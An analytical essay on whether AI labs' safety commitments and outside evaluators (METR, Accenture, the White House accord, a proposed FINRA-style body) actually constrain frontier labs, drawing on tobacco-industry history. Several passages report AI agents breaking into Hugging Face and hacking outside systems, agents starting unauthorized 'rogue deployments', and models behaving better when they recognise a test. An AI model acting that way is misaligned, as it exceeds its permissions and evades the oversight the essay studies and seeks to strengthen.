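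New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while the risks are uncertain. It calls on California to strengthen its capacity to assess models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, an example of how the same small group of experts often advises both sides.

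Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to more. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. This comes close to a promise to pause, although each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company can rewrite its framework, but it must record what changed and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

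How a lab responds to a new legal duty is also evidence. When California began to require summaries of training data, xAI sued to block the law, while OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries. Sokhansanj, writing for the research group LawAI, warns that xAI's arguments about free speech and trade secrets could later be used against other transparency laws. Observers have reason to discount a company's promise of openness if it sues to avoid a modest disclosure, even if it sincerely believes the law violates its rights.

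### Ranking the signals

The table lists actions from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The order is a judgment, based mostly on how much a lab gives up by taking each action. If an insincere lab could take an action without giving anything up, the action can't distinguish it from a sincere lab, even if it is easy to verify.

| Action | Cost to an insincere lab | Can outsiders verify it? | Can the lab reverse it? |
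|---|---|---|---|
| Backing a strict bill that is close to passing | High | Public support, but not private lobbying | Hardly, once it is law |
| Delaying or withholding a model while rivals advance | High, unless it lacks hardware anyway | The delay, but not the reason | At any time |
| Publishing incidents and unflattering research | Moderate to high | What it publishes, but not what it omits | It can stop, but not take back what is out |
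| Freeing staff to criticise it | Moderate | Yes, by asking former staff | Not easily for people it has released |
| Making precise promises in a legally binding framework | Moderate | Partly | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |
| Funding safety research | Low to moderate, since products may benefit | Seldom | Yes |
| Giving investors general warnings | Low | Yes | In later filings |
| Publishing a vague framework | Very low | Yes | Yes |
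| Reporting better scores on benchmarks that track ability | None | Yes | There is nothing to reverse |

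## What outside evaluators should check, and how they can be absorbed

An evaluator with access to a lab's staff and records could find out why the lab delayed a model, or which incidents it chose not to publish. But the evaluator would depend on the lab for that access, which would give the lab some influence over what the public learns.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control. As Mascellino describes them, the company first monitors each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent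 board committee receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

Every report therefore ends up with the company's own directors. None of the four layers lets an outsider hold back a model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for misleading the public and so might have treated a broken promise as deception.

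The internal team will achieve little if executives ignore it. Basu noted that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly would help if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

Anthropic let METR staff into its offices about two weeks after it signed the accord. The accord probably had little to do with this, because Amodei had promised on 12 September to admit outside evaluators, and METR had been assessing the company since August.

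The other signatories had already taken positions or steps of their own. OpenAI had endorsed a bill to require outside evaluators, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body. Elon Musk of xAI wanted rival labs, including some in China, to test one another's models before release. Meta had taken part in a METR assessment with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nvidia is in a different position because it is mainly a chipmaker. This doesn't show whether the five companies have carried out what they signed. Each could help settle this by naming its external auditor and the directors on its committee.

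### Evaluators who work inside the lab

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only when it was finished and about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do serious harm while only the lab's own staff are using it, and the Hugging Face break-in arose well before outsiders would have tested the model. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Apollo is preparing to work inside labs, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

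An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff directly. They might check the same things METR proposes to examine in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*: a lab's internal incidents, whether training hides evidence of worse behaviour, whether AI agents inside the lab could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the lab's own progress.

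EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

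Accenture does not fit that standard well. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and that Anthropic is paying it directly for the evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also helps clients deploy AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its main business. Anthropic acknowledged that money from a pooled fund or a government would be better, and said it was paying because neither source existed yet.

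METR is in a stronger position because it is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or their employees. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the labs' models, which it would need to replace if a lab withdrew it.

### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body to test advanced models before deployment.

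FINRA is a private nonprofit funded mainly by its members, but it has powers that voluntary industry groups lack. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. FINRA can inspect, fine and expel firms, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its work. An AI standards body without similar legal backing would be more like Responsible Care, whose members could ignore the chemical industry's codes without being expelled. With legal backing, it could be more like the nuclear institute, which could hand its findings to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

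The table compares the proposed body with the auditor required by the accord and with Anthropic's two main arrangements.

| Question | Auditor under the accord | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The company | Anthropic | Anthropic | Undecided |
| Who pays? | Unsettled | METR's donors, though labs provide free use of models | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture | Undecided, but FINRA's members fund it |
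| What can the evaluator see? | Whether the controls work | Much of what an employee can | Much of what an employee can, with details unsettled | Models before release |
| What can it publish? | Unsettled | Its conclusions, subject to redactions | Unsettled | Undecided |
| Who can stop a release? | The company | Anthropic | Anthropic | Undecided |

The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI endorsed, would legally require embedded evaluators. It also provides for licensing them, so OpenAI's support is some evidence against the prediction that labs prefer auditors they choose themselves. The evidence is weak while Congress remains deadlocked over AI, because OpenAI gives up nothing by supporting a bill that doesn't pass.

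### What METR could publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact sensitive details. For an assessment published in November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

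METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety concern, and the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR had reserved the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

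Readers still can't check the result. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Readers can't tell which of these figures the redacted evidence supports. Investors accept a financial audit without seeing every invoice, but regulators license financial auditors and investors can sue them. Readers of METR's assessment have to rely largely on METR's reputation.

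### Whether labs act on the findings

A thorough and honest evaluation may still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, looked for public evidence that labs had responded to outsiders' findings. The authors collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

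A minority of the findings, 211 in all, reported a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or at an identifiable developer. The authors used the labs' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The authors then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

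They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The share that labs ignored may be lower, because a lab may fix a fault without announcing the fix or crediting the person who found it. But even if labs quietly dealt with half of those 154 findings, they left the other 77, or 43% of the total, without an adequate response. The study also couldn't include warnings that evaluators gave in confidence before a release, which labs may be more willing to act on.

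Governments did little to make up for this. The authors found that 40 of the 211 findings had some influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal rules on how companies must respond to findings and how repairs are checked, as in the food, drug and transport industries. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix what evaluators find.

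Events in 2026 show that a published warning can achieve little alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that AI agents inside the leading labs plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, though they could not have made these hard to stop. METR published the report in May, after working with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in differed somewhat from the failure METR had described, and METR had no power to make OpenAI tighten its controls anyway.

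*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only when the tests are rigorous and the results inform decisions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal teams, for use "where appropriate". An evaluator working on those terms may improve a lab's analysis, but the lab decides when an outside assessment is appropriate.

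### How labs absorb evaluators

The Tennessee Valley Authority gave farmers' associations a public role while its staff kept control, which Selznick called formal co-optation. An embedded evaluator could end up in the same position. Gyges (2026) thinks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR already has, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

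Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. The charge that METR isn't independent is harder to support, since METR disclosed those ties itself and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. The greater danger may be that evaluators avoid certain questions, perhaps without noticing, because they want to be invited back. Familiarity may have a similar effect, as it seems to have had in the factory audits.

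Funding creates another form of dependence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced who carried out 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that labs publish about new models. The labs did 68% themselves. A small, recurring group of outside evaluators did the rest, and some received funding from the developers they were helping to evaluate. The evaluators' other funding also came largely from the same few sources, so a change in one funder's priorities could affect several evaluators at once. Adopting Gujarat's central fund and random assignment of auditors would reduce the dependence on labs, but the fund would need a secure source of income, such as a compulsory levy.

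People also move between labs and the organisations that evaluate them. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR before he led Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise that few people have, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to judge that lab leniently. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year. AI evaluators could adopt a similar waiting period.

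Labs can also influence the methods that evaluators use. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which recommended ways to design outside tests. OpenAI hoped these recommendations would inform emerging standards. It knows a good deal about testing its own models, and its advice may well be sound. But if labs write the standards, evaluators may concentrate on the risks for which labs already have good answers.

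Published indexes have a related problem, since a lab can learn which documents earn credit and write them. An index can partly prevent this by asking for evidence that a policy was used, such as the number of whistleblower complaints and their outcomes, and by adding a few checks that companies can't prepare for. These changes make scores from different years harder to compare.

*why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a lab may release any model in which evaluators find no danger, the evaluators have to prove that the model is dangerous instead of the lab having to prove that it is safe. Experts also disagree about how to measure the danger, so finding none isn't very reassuring. The objection would apply less to a rule that required the lab to argue that its model is safe and had the evaluator look for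 flaws in that argument, because the burden would stay with the lab.

### Tobacco money and research after 1954

The tobacco industry is the best-known example of an industry using independent experts to delay action against it. In the early 1950s, studies of patients and experiments on mice linked smoking to cancer. In January 1954, the main American cigarette makers responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said they did not believe their products were harmful, but promised to support research into the question through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research.

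The committee had a board of reputable scientists and a respected director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little. It gave out nearly $300 million in grants over four decades. Much of the research was sound, but a large share concerned heredity, viruses and the basic biology of cancer instead of the effects of cigarettes. The companies could cite the grants as evidence of their concern and the unanswered questions as a reason to wait, so they didn't need researchers to falsify anything. Industry lawyers also chose some "special projects", bypassing the scientific board. The council closed under a legal settlement with American states in 1998, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had deceived the public for decades.

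Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) later examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The difference remained after they accounted for the quality of the reviews. The industry may have sought out researchers who already agreed with it, changed the minds of those it paid, or both, but in any case its money made their view more prominent.

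In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that both industries used research money to appear responsible, to influence universities and the questions researchers asked, and to find sympathetic academics. Among computer science faculty at four leading universities, they found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could determine had received support from large technology companies.

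The comparison with tobacco has limits. Technology companies fund much ordinary computer science research, and a professor who once had a company fellowship may feel no obligation to the company. Unlike Barnes and Bero, Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from others. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, while AI has many beneficial uses. Tobacco companies also denied the danger of their product for decades, whereas several AI labs warn publicly that theirs could be catastrophic.

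AI labs resemble other industries most closely in their control over which questions critics investigate. A lab that admits to serious risks can still direct evaluators towards a model's abilities and away from the lab's security, staffing or release decisions. An evaluator could then do accurate work for years without examining the decisions that matter most. Evaluators should therefore publish the questions they asked to investigate and the ones the lab refused, even when they can't publish the answers.

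### A checklist for evaluators

The history of the older industries and the labs' own record suggest six checks. Outsiders can do much of the work from public documents, but some requires access to staff.

1. **Compare successive versions of a framework.** Look for duties that have become goals or recommendations, and for thresholds that moved as models approached them.
2. **Log deadlines and lapsed promises.** Record each promise when the lab makes it, and keep it on the list if the lab stops mentioning it, as many companies did with their 2020 climate targets.
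3. **Separate procedures from results.** Publishing a report is a procedure. A safer model, or a public that understands the risk, is a result.
4. **Look for decisions that went against revenue.** Find out what the lab gave up, who decided, and whether it had another reason to do the same thing.
5. **Ask staff in confidence.** Choose whom to interview without the managers' help, and don't tell managers who said what.
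6. **Record findings that the lab ignored.** Note the date of each finding and decide in advance what would count as a response.

When Anthropic revised its scaling policy to promise a full risk report every three to six months, it also raised its threshold for models that automate AI research. Evaluators can find such changes by comparing each version of the policy with the previous one, and they should compare versions of the risk reports too. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR published its original review, an updated one and a description of the differences between them.

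Anthropic issued reports in February and August, consistent with its timetable, and the next should appear by about February 2027. It seems to have followed the procedure, but the public wording of the August report, though defensible, omitted the uncertainty that mattered most. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two, although it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

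The report concluded that the risk was low, so it gave Anthropic no obvious reason to sacrifice revenue. The company did sacrifice revenue in November through its training delay and its 14-day wait. The wait addresses the same risk as the report. An embedded evaluator could check internal records to see whether the report or METR's criticism influenced these decisions, or whether Anthropic would have made them anyway.

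METR's interviews with about 15 employees are a start on the staff check. An evaluator could also ask some of the employees who can read the complete reports whether the public version gave a fair impression, and whether anyone had objected to the wording before publication.

The list of ignored findings should have a provisional entry for 5 November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could respond by accepting the finding, publishing evidence against it, or changing its threshold and explaining why. If its next risk report does none of these, the evaluator should record the finding as ignored.
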